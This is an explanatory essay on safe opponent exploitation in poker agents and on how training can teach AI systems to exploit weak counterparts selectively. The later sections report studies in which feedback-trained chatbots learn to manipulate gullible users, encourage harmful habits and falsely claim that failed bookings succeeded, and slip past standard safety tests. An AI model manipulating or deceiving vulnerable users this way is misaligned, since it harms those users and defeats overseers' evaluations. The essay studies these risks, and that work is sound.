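Johanson and colleagues chose p in advance, using a model built from a huge amount of data. An agent that meets a stranger has to build its model during the match and decide how far to trust it. Johanson and Bowling (2009) partly addressed this in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* by applying p separately at each decision. Li and Huang use the same form of response in their 2026 method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR). The method raises p as evidence accumulates and checks each new strategy before the agent plays it.

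The agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. In Leduc Hold'em, it groups similar situations into 12 pools, tracks 30 action frequencies across them, and computes a confidence interval for each frequency. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable if the agent checks the data once, but an agent that checks after every hand will eventually see a false deviation by chance. Li and Huang therefore use confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that allow for repeated checks. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly reporting any of the 30 frequencies as a mistake.

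The agent treats a frequency as a mistake only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Where it hasn't confirmed a mistake, it assumes equilibrium play. Where it has, it assumes the smallest mistake that fits the data. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in some pool, and the interval for this opponent runs from 45% to 75%. The agent models the opponent as folding 15 points more often than equilibrium, although the best single estimate is 30 points.

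At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent computes restricted responses to this model at increasing values of p. Before playing one, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy beyond the value of the game, a number Li and Huang call a certificate. The agent plays the strategy only if the certificate is within a budget, which they set at 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc. Otherwise, it stays at a lower p.

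The guarantee holds because the game is zero-sum. If no opponent can average more than B above their value of the game, the agent can't average more than B below its own. This doesn't depend on the model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's profit but can't push its expected loss over the budget. Computing the certificate in Leduc takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for the restricted response. However, the method only works in games small enough to search completely, which rules out full Texas Hold'em.

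Li and Huang also measured how much a restricted response gains when its model of the opponent is exactly right. Against one opponent who calls far too often, the response at p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. The figures varied a lot between opponents, and the agent could gain almost nothing from a mild deviator within the budget. Playing the full best response in half of the hands is less safe, because the agent keeps half of that response's exploitability. In the main test, such an agent reached an exploitability of 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget.

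In that test, the agents faced 24 scripted opponents, half with one or two isolated blunders and half with small errors across all their decisions. In the last fifth of the match, CS-RNR earned 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play. The main comparison was a "binary gate", which tries a suspected exploit in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only once those hands have proved profitable. It gained 0.034 chips a hand, so CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much. A best response with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169, more than five times as much as CS-RNR.

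To test the limit on losses, Li and Huang had the agent play opponents who adapt to it. One recomputes a perfect response whenever the agent changes its strategy. Another makes mistakes until the agent starts exploiting them, then switches to exploiting the agent. Across Leduc, a small version of Liar's Dice and a larger Leduc game, the expected loss stayed within the certificate in all 36,000 hands, allowing a numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. In Leduc, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to the opponent who pretended to be weak, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. The theorem already guarantees the limit, so the test mainly checks that the code meets the theorem's assumptions. It also shows that the agent can limit its losses to an opponent who fakes weakness and still exploit players who really are weak.

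A budget of this kind is looser than strict safety because the agent may risk it even if it has received no gifts. In Kuhn poker, a budget of 0.05 chips a hand would let the first player bluff with 15% of Jacks and so take money from the opponent who folds every Queen, which strict safety would not allow.

### Larger games and unreliable beliefs

Programs for large games revise their strategy during a hand by re-solving only the remaining part of the game, called a subgame. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds exploitation to this step. Its method, safe exploitation search, can move smoothly between cautious play and a best response to the agent's current model of the opponent, with a proven upper limit on the agent's own exploitability. The agent can update its model during play without recomputing a strategy for the whole game.

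In a game as large as Texas Hold'em, even the cautious strategy is only an approximate equilibrium, so a strong opponent could already exploit it to some extent. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, therefore propose a standard called adaptation safety, which requires that trying to exploit an opponent not make the agent more exploitable. Jeary and Turrini's versions of the gift methods follow the same idea. They replace the value of the game in the tally with the worst that the agent's starting strategy could do.

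An agent may also be given a belief about its counterpart, for instance that it is an aggressive type of player, without knowing whether to trust that belief. In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) work out what such a belief can be worth in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent believes that the other player will show heads, and shows heads itself with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the belief is right, the agent averages λ, which is 1 − λ less than the 1 it could have earned. If the other player always shows tails, the agent averages −λ, which is 1 + λ less than it could have earned.

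The two shortfalls always add up to 2, so whatever the agent gains by trusting a belief that is correct, it loses by the same amount if the belief is false. Li, Handina and colleagues prove that no strategy in this game avoids this trade-off. Matching pennies has no gifts, and in other games the agent can gain much more relative to what it risks, as the example of the opponent who calls too often shows.

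### Whose losses do the guarantees limit?

All these guarantees limit what the exploiter can lose. For an agent with exploitability of at most ε, the guarantee is

agent's average winnings ≥ v − ε, against every opponent.

In a zero-sum game, this also limits how much an opponent can win, which matters only to opponents good enough to beat the agent. A weak player would need a limit on how much the agent can win from them. None of these methods includes one, so an agent can take everything a novice has and still satisfy the condition.

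Victims' losses can differ greatly under the same limit, as Johanson and colleagues' results show. Each restricted response risked about 100, but the response to PsOpti4 took 49 more from its target than equilibrium play did, while the response to A60 took 489 more.

"Safe" still means safe for the agent when the counterpart is a person. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method for exploiting opponents' habits, including those of people who play table tennis against a robot. It is safe in that the robot's expected payoff very probably stays above the minimum it could guarantee itself. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, extend the idea beyond zero-sum games, with a safety margin based on how much risk the agent will tolerate. In such games, one side's loss is not necessarily the other's gain, so we can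 infer even less about what happens to the counterpart from a limit on the agent's loss.

A limit on risk indirectly protects weak players, because an agent that must stay close to equilibrium can't fully exploit them. The restricted response won only 27% as much as the best response against A60, the weaker program, and 62% as much against PsOpti4, so the limit blocked a larger share of the possible exploitation of A60. Under strict safety, an agent can't exploit players like the nit at all. But these protections are side effects, and they depend on how much risk the designer allows.

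Jeary and Turrini's results show how unreliable such protection is. In a six-card version of Kuhn poker, they gave the agent increasingly crude starting strategies. The starting strategy's worst-case result fell from −0.061 to −0.098 a hand, and the guarantee fell with it. Without exploitation, the crudest strategy won 0.036 a hand from a random player, compared with 0.141 for near-equilibrium play. With exploitation up to the tally, the agent with the crudest start won more from the random player, 0.481 a hand compared with 0.270 for the agent that started near equilibrium. All of these agents met the standard Jeary and Turrini set.

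Safe exploitation may leave weak players worse off overall. A company that runs a poker program has a good reason not to have it play best responses, because strong opponents would exploit them. A method that limits this danger removes that reason, but most novices can still be exploited.

### Are the weakest players exploited first?

Methods that wait for evidence seem likely to exploit the weakest players soonest, since large errors take fewer observations to confirm than small ones. Under Li and Huang's formula for the width of their intervals, an agent needs about 20 observations to confirm a frequency 60 percentage points away from equilibrium, about 100 for one 33 points away, and about 860 for one 18 points away. These counts assume that the observed frequency equals the true one.

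The rule also exploits opponents selectively by design. An opponent who plays the exact equilibrium has at least a 95% chance of facing only equilibrium play for the whole match, while an opponent who makes large, frequent errors soon faces a strategy that targets those errors. Li and Huang's agent typically raised p to 0.7 against an opponent with one strong, isolated mistake, but only to 0.2 against one near equilibrium. Of the 12 opponents whose small errors were spread across the game, it acted against only two within 800 hands. With a detector better suited to long matches, it acted against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

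However, some of the players who escaped for longest were very weak. The spread-out errors would have been worth between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand to a best response. An error also has to come up in play before an agent can detect it. In the larger Leduc game, Li and Huang tested three opponents with blunders worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a best response, and CS-RNR earned nothing from any of them in 800 hands. The blunders occurred in a situation that the agent's equilibrium play rarely reached. Their selection procedure had favoured rare situations, so these cases show that a large mistake can stay hidden, but not how often this happens.

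Errors can also cancel out in the counts. A player who folds far too often with one hand and far too rarely with a similar one may fold at the pool's average rate overall. Strict safety changes the order again because it depends on gifts. A player who calls with a Jack immediately gives the agent something to risk, while the nit could play 10,000 hands without giving it anything.

So the inference holds for large, consistent errors in common situations but fails for many other kinds of weakness. The inference may matter less for people who play only briefly. In Li and Huang's Leduc matches, 800 hands gave the agent between 40 and 155 observations in each pool. At that rate, someone who leaves after 50 hands provides at most about 10 per pool, enough to confirm only a gap of more than 77 points. Leaving early protects such a player because the agent starts every match with no information about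 its opponent. An agent that had already learned to recognize weak play from thousands of other people could need far less evidence.

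## When does training produce an agent that exploits only the weak?

An agent can learn selective exploitation without its developer intending it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so an agent may come to pick out weak counterparts simply because this pays. Four conditions make that outcome likely:

- Some of the counterparts in training are weak enough to exploit.
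- Something the agent can observe, such as their past moves or the way they write, reveals who they are.
- The agent earns more reward by treating them differently.
- Exploiting strong counterparts is costly, for example because they retaliate or leave.

An agent that never meets a weak counterpart gets no reward for exploiting one. If the agent can't tell who is weak, it has to treat everyone alike. If a poker program earns the same reward for winning a match by one chip as by a thousand, it gets no extra reward for exploiting a novice it would beat anyway. And if trying to exploit strong counterparts carries no penalty, the agent does best by trying it on everybody.

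### When does it pay to be selective?

A simple model puts numbers on these conditions. Suppose a share q of counterparts are weak. Compared with the agent's usual conduct, exploiting a weak counterpart gains g, and trying the same thing on a strong one loses c. An agent that tries to exploit everyone gains an average of

qg − (1 − q)c,

so blanket exploitation pays only if qg exceeds (1 − q)c. Now suppose the agent exploits only those who look weak. It correctly picks out a share t of the weak (the detection rate) and mistakenly picks out a share f of the strong (the false-alarm rate). It gains an average of

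qtg − (1 − q)fc,

so selective exploitation pays if qtg exceeds (1 − q)fc.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 counterparts are weak and that g and c are both 1. An agent that tries to exploit everyone gains 20 and loses 980, an average of −0.96 per counterpart. An agent with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 tries to exploit, on average, 18 of the weak and 9.8 of the strong, so about a third of its targets are strong. Its net gain is 8.2, or 0.0082 per counterpart, which is small but more than the zero it would get by leaving everyone alone.

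The condition for selective exploitation can also be written as

t/f > (1 − q)c / (qg).

If g and c are equal, exploitation is profitable only if the detection rate is more than 49 times the false-alarm rate when 2% of counterparts are weak, more than 9 times when 10% are, and higher than it when half are. Rare victims are hard to exploit profitably because even a few false alarms among the many strong counterparts cancel the gains. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 would turn the profit into a loss.

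Repeated play can supply evidence this strong fairly quickly. Suppose weak players in Kuhn poker always fold a Queen to a bet, strong players call one time in three, and everyone sees the cards after each hand. A strong player then folds ten Queens in a row with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. An agent that waits for ten folds without a call therefore detects every weak player and mistakes only 1.7% of strong players for weak ones, so the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate is 58. Waiting for nine folds would give a ratio of only 38.

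Selective exploitation may be profitable and still earn less than exploiting everyone, because a selective agent misses some of the weak. It does better than blanket exploitation if

(1 − q)(1 − f)c > q(1 − t)g.

In the example, this holds as long as c is above about 0.002. So strong counterparts need to impose only a very small cost on the agent to make it leave most of them alone, and this doesn't protect the weak. A complaints procedure that only experienced customers use could have the same effect.

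Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, derived the same kind of inequality for fraud, where the scammer loses the effort wasted on people who never pay. In one of his examples, a scammer can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 90% of the time, and a successful attempt gains nine times what a failed one loses. If a tenth of the population are potential victims, the most profitable plan is to target 82% of them and 18% of everyone else. If only one person in a hundred is a potential victim, the best plan is to target about 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else. So when potential victims become 10 times rarer, actual victims become about 24 times rarer.

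Herley argues that scammers tell far-fetched stories about West African riches to get victims to identify themselves. The stories put off almost everyone except the most gullible, so the scammers spend time only on promising replies. A bargaining agent could do the same with an opening offer that only a naive person would take seriously. However, wasted effort matters much less to a program than to a human scammer. Herley points out that spam costs almost nothing to send, so the sender has no reason to be selective. Cheap AI labour might likewise make some kinds of exploitation less selective, because trying them on everyone would be affordable.

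It is also harder to learn whom to target when victims are rare. Herley describes a Catch-22 in which scammers must recognize victims accurately to make a profit, but must find many victims before they can recognize them. An agent in training has the same problem. At first it can't tell weak from strong, so t equals f, and in the example each attempt at exploitation loses 0.96 on average. Training may then teach the agent to stop exploiting altogether before it learns to be selective. An agent that starts with some ability to judge people has an advantage. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by and about gullible people, which may help explain how models in one experiment, described in the next section, learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

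### Training against weak and strong opponents

*AlphaExploitem*, the poker agent from May 2026 that reads a record of earlier hands, learned under all four conditions. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against a mixture of three pools of opponents. The first is a small league of the strongest past versions of the agent. The current version periodically plays every member of the league and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own rating is higher. The second pool contains scripted weak players, such as the nit and the maniac. The third is a buffer of other past versions of the agent, which may have odd flaws. These past versions also read the record of earlier hands, so they can adapt to the agent and punish its mistakes.

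The agent's reward is the chips it wins. Nobody tells it which opponent it is facing or how good that opponent is, but it receives every action and every revealed card from the session's finished hands. One part of the network summarizes each finished hand, and another combines the summaries into a description of the session so far. Separate parts process the cards and betting in the current hand, so Murgoci and colleagues can hide the history without removing anything else the agent needs to play.

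They ran this test in Leduc Hold'em as well as in Kuhn poker. The table compares the agent's average winnings per hand with what an equilibrium strategy and a perfect best response would earn against the same opponents. The last column averages the figures Murgoci and colleagues give for each opponent.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | Agent, history hidden | Agent with history | Perfect best response |
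|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, 12 unseen | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, 7 from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, 7 unseen | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without the history, the agent earned about as much as an equilibrium player in three of the four rows. It earned at least twice as much in every row when it had the history. In Leduc, the agent gained the most from the most exploitable opponents, such as the maniac, while cautious players like the nit lost little.

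Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones. Its winnings in Leduc poker seem to support this, but they are hard to compare because the unfamiliar opponents were easier to exploit. The agent captured about 62% of the extra profit available beyond equilibrium play from familiar Leduc opponents and 45% from unfamiliar ones. In Kuhn poker, the shares were about 92% and 37%. The skill therefore carries over to new opponents, but much of it is lost. The unfamiliar opponents were also mostly variations on the same styles, such as a less aggressive "maniac" and a less cautious "nit".

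Against an equilibrium player in Leduc, the agent nearly broke even by the end of training. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that it recognizes strong opponents and plays accordingly. However, as the Kuhn poker examples showed, a greedy strategy can also break even against a fixed equilibrium player. A better test would pit the agent against a strong opponent who adapts, and check whether the agent becomes more cautious as it sees more evidence of the opponent's skill.

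It is also unclear how much the weak opponents in training contributed. An agent trained only on the league earned about 0.5 a hand from the familiar Leduc opponents, less than half as much as the full agent. But neither that agent nor the other one used for comparison could read the history. Separating the effect of the weak opponents from the effect of reading the history would require training the full network without any weak opponents. This would take little compute, since training the Leduc agent took 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

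In *StratFormer*, the designers wrote selectivity directly into the training. For each opponent, Caen and colleagues calculated a weight

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Training pushed the network toward equilibrium play with weight λ and toward the best response with weight 1 − λ. Against an equilibrium player λ is 0.35, and against anyone with an exploitability of 0.40 or more it is 0. The network never saw ε, so it had to judge each opponent from that opponent's moves.

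A variant with λ fixed at 0 for everyone gained almost as much from weak opponents, about 0.10 big blinds a hand, but Caen and colleagues report that it lost more to an equilibrium player. They tested it on fewer hands and skipped the first phase of training, in which the network only learns to predict its opponents. Even so, the result suggests that training an agent to respond as well as possible to each opponent is enough to make it exploit weak players, without an explicit rule about them, because exploiting a weak player is the best response.

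### Why equals may learn to cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in poker, which is zero-sum, an agent can do well by helping its opponent. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but over many rounds a player may cooperate to get cooperation back.

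In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents play this game for 100 rounds at a time. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against scripted players. Each scripted player had five fixed, randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under two different training methods.

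To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against the scripted players. It learned to identify each of them during the game and switch to the best response, a form of in-context adaptation. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means getting the other side to keep cooperating while taking the larger share. Under one training method, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, its victim can't have averaged more than 0.5. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both moved toward full cooperation. But one training method was unstable, and some pairs trained with it later went back to defecting.

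Weis and colleagues found that cooperation gave way to mutual defection when agents trained only against another learning agent. The same happened when agents received a description of each scripted opponent, or a marker for a learning one, at the start of the game. According to Weis and colleagues, an agent has to adapt during the game only if its opponents vary and it doesn't know which one it is facing. Adapting leaves an agent open to extortion, and mutual extortion pushed these agents toward cooperation.

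This is partly reassuring, because training an agent to read its counterparts and respond selfishly doesn't have to produce one that exploits everyone it can read. If the counterpart can do the same, the two may settle on an outcome that is good for both. In the experiment with labels, telling agents whom they were dealing with made the outcome of this game worse for both sides, which counts against disclosure as a simple remedy.

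But the cooperation depends on both sides having similar abilities. Players that could adapt but couldn't apply pressure in return were extorted. Early in the mixed training, the agents also defected heavily against scripted players that didn't behave like tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The payoffs explain why. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and each round in which the other player cooperates raises it by 2, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it brings more than half a round of extra cooperation in return. A person who always cooperates, out of trust or because they haven't understood the game, gives nothing extra in return, so the agent does best by defecting every time. It then gains 2 a round and the person loses 1. The agents would also defect against a player who never cooperates, so heavy defection alone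 doesn't show that they were targeting trusting players.

An earlier experiment with more elaborate training had similar results. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, mixed agents that watch how others learn over many games with naive learners that see only the current game. The agents with the longer view extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, again without labels. When the researchers removed the naive learners from the pool, the remaining agents fell into mutual defection, so their cooperation had depended on training with weaker agents they could extort.

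Being exploited in this way doesn't always leave the weaker party worse off. Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players harvest apples, which grow faster if somebody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze each other for a while. The naive learners were exploited by the more capable agent in the sense that they did more than half of the cleaning. But they earned more on average than they did with agents trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and the players froze each other less.

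Language models can learn to take advantage of others' learning too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained language-model agents against opponents that were still learning and had different starting habits, and the agents exploited all of them. In repeated matching pennies, where equal players average 0, the agents earned 0.98 a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, they stopped cooperating sooner against opponents that started out more cooperative, and had to encourage uncooperative opponents for longer before exploiting them. But the researchers trained a separate agent for each opponent, so no single agent had to decide whom to exploit.

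### How scoring changes what agents learn

An agent can learn different things from the same opponents depending on how its results are scored. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs in two ways. The "total bankroll" ranking added up each program's winnings against all the others. The "instant run-off" ranking removed the program with the worst total, recalculated the totals without it, and repeated this until one program was left.

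Suppose three programs enter. Steady plays close to equilibrium, Greedy exploits weak play, and Novice plays badly. Steady wins 10 chips from Novice and 5 from Greedy. Greedy wins 50 from Novice. The totals are 45 for Greedy, 15 for Steady and −60 for Novice, so Greedy wins on total bankroll. In the run-off, Novice goes out first, so the 50 chips Greedy won from Novice no longer count. Steady then beats Greedy by 5 chips and wins.

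The organizers intended this difference. For the competition's second year, AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that hosted it, announced that programs could be judged on robustness or on their ability "to exploit weaker opponents for more money". Teams built their programs accordingly. Gibson (2012) explains in *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI* that his University of Alberta group entered an approximate equilibrium in the two-player run-off events. For the total bankroll events, it changed its method from year to year to try to take more money from weaker players.

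The results also often differed. In 2010, different programs won the two rankings in both two-player games (University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, 2010). In the no-limit game, where players may bet any amount, Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian4 won on total bankroll and Alberta's Hyperborean won the run-off. Each team had entered a separate version for each ranking, and each came third in the one it didn't win.

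The 2012 no-limit event is a cleaner comparison because Alberta entered the same program, Hyperborean, in both rankings. Hyperborean didn't lose a match to any opponent and won the run-off, but it came second to Little.Rock on total bankroll. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Little.Rock won by taking a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries. A fixed style of play could also explain this result, as it could Grok 4's large wins in the language-model tests.

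In that year's limit game, by contrast, Slumbot won both rankings by playing close to equilibrium. Alberta's bankroll entry, which switched between several strategies to exploit its opponents, finished fourth. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Alberta entry won more from a few opponents but would often have done better by playing its approximate equilibrium. The likely reason is that many of the other entries were also close to equilibrium, and a score that rewards exploitation has little effect when few opponents can be exploited.

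A company that trains a chatbot to maximize its average rating uses something like the total bankroll ranking. A very high rating from one easily influenced user can make up for several mediocre ratings from others, so training can reward the model for identifying users it can influence. A run-off would mostly remove that reward, because results against the weakest would soon stop counting. But it wouldn't penalize exploitation. A program that plays the equilibrium against experts and exploits novices as much as it can could win under both rules.

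## Do language models trained on user feedback single out vulnerable users?

In simulations, language models trained on user feedback can learn to single out vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained to win approval from simulated users. It learned to encourage harmful habits in the few users who rewarded this, while giving everyone else sound advice. Evidence from real products shows that training on approval can make a chatbot too agreeable, but it doesn't show that the chatbot treats vulnerable users differently.

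### Approval and chips

Developers have mostly trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Ratings from users are free and reflect what customers like, so developers have become interested in using those too. A thumbs-up then becomes a reward, like chips in poker, and an agent may get more of either reward if it can tell people apart.

Unlike a poker player who loses a chip, however, a user who gives a thumbs-up loses nothing, and may be responding to either good advice or flattery. Approval scores can therefore rise whether users are doing better or worse, so someone has to measure the harm separately.

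When a chatbot is trained on user feedback, the user also determines its reward. The chatbot can therefore earn a thumbs-up by falsely telling a customer that it has booked their flight, whereas a poker program can't win a pot by misleading its opponent about who won the hand. Training may even reward a program for changing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a program that recommends political content and earns reward when users engage with it. The program consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because polarized users responded more reliably to later ones.

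A chatbot can also gain only limited approval from each user, who can give a response at most one thumbs-up, whereas a poker player can win a thousand chips from a reckless opponent. Suppose that 2% of users would rate harmful encouragement 9 out of 10 and sound advice 5. A chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to those users raises its average rating by 0.08 points. A company watching the average might never notice such a small gain, but training can still reinforce the behavior that produces it.

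### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. They put it in four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** the user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and is tempted to carry on.
- **Booking assistance:** the user wants a flight, a hotel, a table or tickets. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error.
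- **Action advice:** the user asks whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Political questions:** the user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own opinion.

In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations in a setting. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot toward the top sixteenth of the conversations, as if they had received a thumbs-up, and away from the bottom sixteenth, as if they had received a thumbs-down. The next round started with the updated chatbot.

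They call a user "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for approval to sell medicine from the pharmacy. The chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

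Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants this kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who rewarded sound advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a note about the user, like those a commercial chatbot may keep from earlier chats. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

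Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the other 98% properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as gameable users became rarer. Williams and colleagues also gave the trained chatbot two users who differed only in their character traits, and it encouraged only the gullible one. This comes close to the earlier test for selective exploitation.

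The chatbot could learn from very few victims because of how the training examples were chosen. A round of 160 conversations would include about three gameable users, but the training used only the ten best and ten worst conversations, so a single harmful reply with a very high rating could supply a tenth of the positive examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that this selection lets even an unlikely harmful strategy enter the training.

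### How the chatbot recognized gameable users

A model given a note that a user is gullible doesn't have to infer it, so Williams and colleagues tested four versions of the therapy conversations without such a note. Half the users in these versions were gameable.

In one version, the user's message made it fairly clear whether the user was gameable, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. In another, the message gave only faint hints, and the chatbot struggled to tell users apart after a single message but had no trouble in two-turn conversations.

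A third version gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that only their later replies could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others, a ratio of 3.75. If it gains as much from harmful behavior toward a gameable user as it loses from the same behavior toward anyone else, targeting is worthwhile only when this ratio exceeds 1 if half the users are gameable, or 49 if 2% are. So targeting a small minority probably requires clearer cues than these replies gave. Williams and colleagues also expect the 75% and 20% to change with the share of gameable users.

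In the last version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it takes longer to learn that harmful replies are rewarded. The colour experiment shows that the chatbot needs no concept of vulnerability. Any visible trait that correlates with rewarding harmful replies is enough, and in real conversations that could be something as innocent as a hobby or a turn of phrase.

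Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often wrote a plan to manipulate them. But a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

### Why the fixes and the tests fell short

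Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to every round by mixing in examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public datasets. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting, and the chatbot could still learn from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Customers would eventually discover a missing reservation, but they might never suspect that the chatbot had discouraged their trip because its booking tool was broken.

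Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues tested for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same. This is probably because the test questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Testing with a realistic mix of users would not help much if only the average were reported. If 2% of users were gameable, a chatbot that harmed all of them and nobody else would still behave well 98% of the time.

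Adding safety data improved the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour from therapy talk, so a company relying on these tests could easily think its fix had worked. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting the chatbot's replies to the kinds of conversations it was trained on. Usually only the company that trained the model can do this, and the researchers' own judge model still had trouble recognizing the subtler harms in booking assistance and action advice.

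### Objections and replies

No real users took part in the experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent most users and that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, but they say they meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Their argument holds if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. Users might do so because they like having their views confirmed, because they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, or because they can't see what the chatbot has done.

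This reply is partly persuasive, but the simulated users rated every conversation, and the gameable ones all got their preferences from the same prompt. Real users seldom rate anything, and someone who wants encouragement to drink on Friday may want help to stop on Monday. Feedback from a real minority of 2% would therefore be a much weaker signal than feedback from the simulated one.

Testing the training loop on real people would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, probably unethical. Williams and colleagues point instead to a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on annotators' ratings had similar effects in less serious settings. They argue that users should be easier to game than annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only use tricks that work on annotators in general.

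The models were also small by today's standards, including a Google Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Harmful behaviour increased in the Gemma 2 models too. Finally, the chatbot trained on conversations of only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the behaviour was no more harmful. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

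### Are larger models more or less selective?

Eshuijs and colleagues followed up this work by training 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings. They gave each model equal numbers of gameable and other users. Their main measure is how much more harmful a model's replies are to gameable users than to the rest, which is a direct measure of selectivity. Another language model scored the harm, and its scores agreed with three human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other.

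The effect of model size depended on the setting. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and the largest gap it reached in training. A value of 1 would mean larger models were always more selective, and −1 would mean they were always less selective.

| Setting | What revealed a gameable user | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Notes describing the user as insecure and easily persuaded | −0.84 |
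| Action advice | A message that seeks validation | +0.81 |
| Political questions | A message that sounds set in its views | +0.72 |

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and selectivity. Adding notes about vulnerable users had little reliable effect on its own. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the users' writing style no longer showed that they were vulnerable. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more carefully to an explicit statement that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it.

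This is worrying because people rarely say that they are easily led. A general-purpose chatbot that has to judge its users by their tone seems closer to the action-advice case than to the therapy-talk case.

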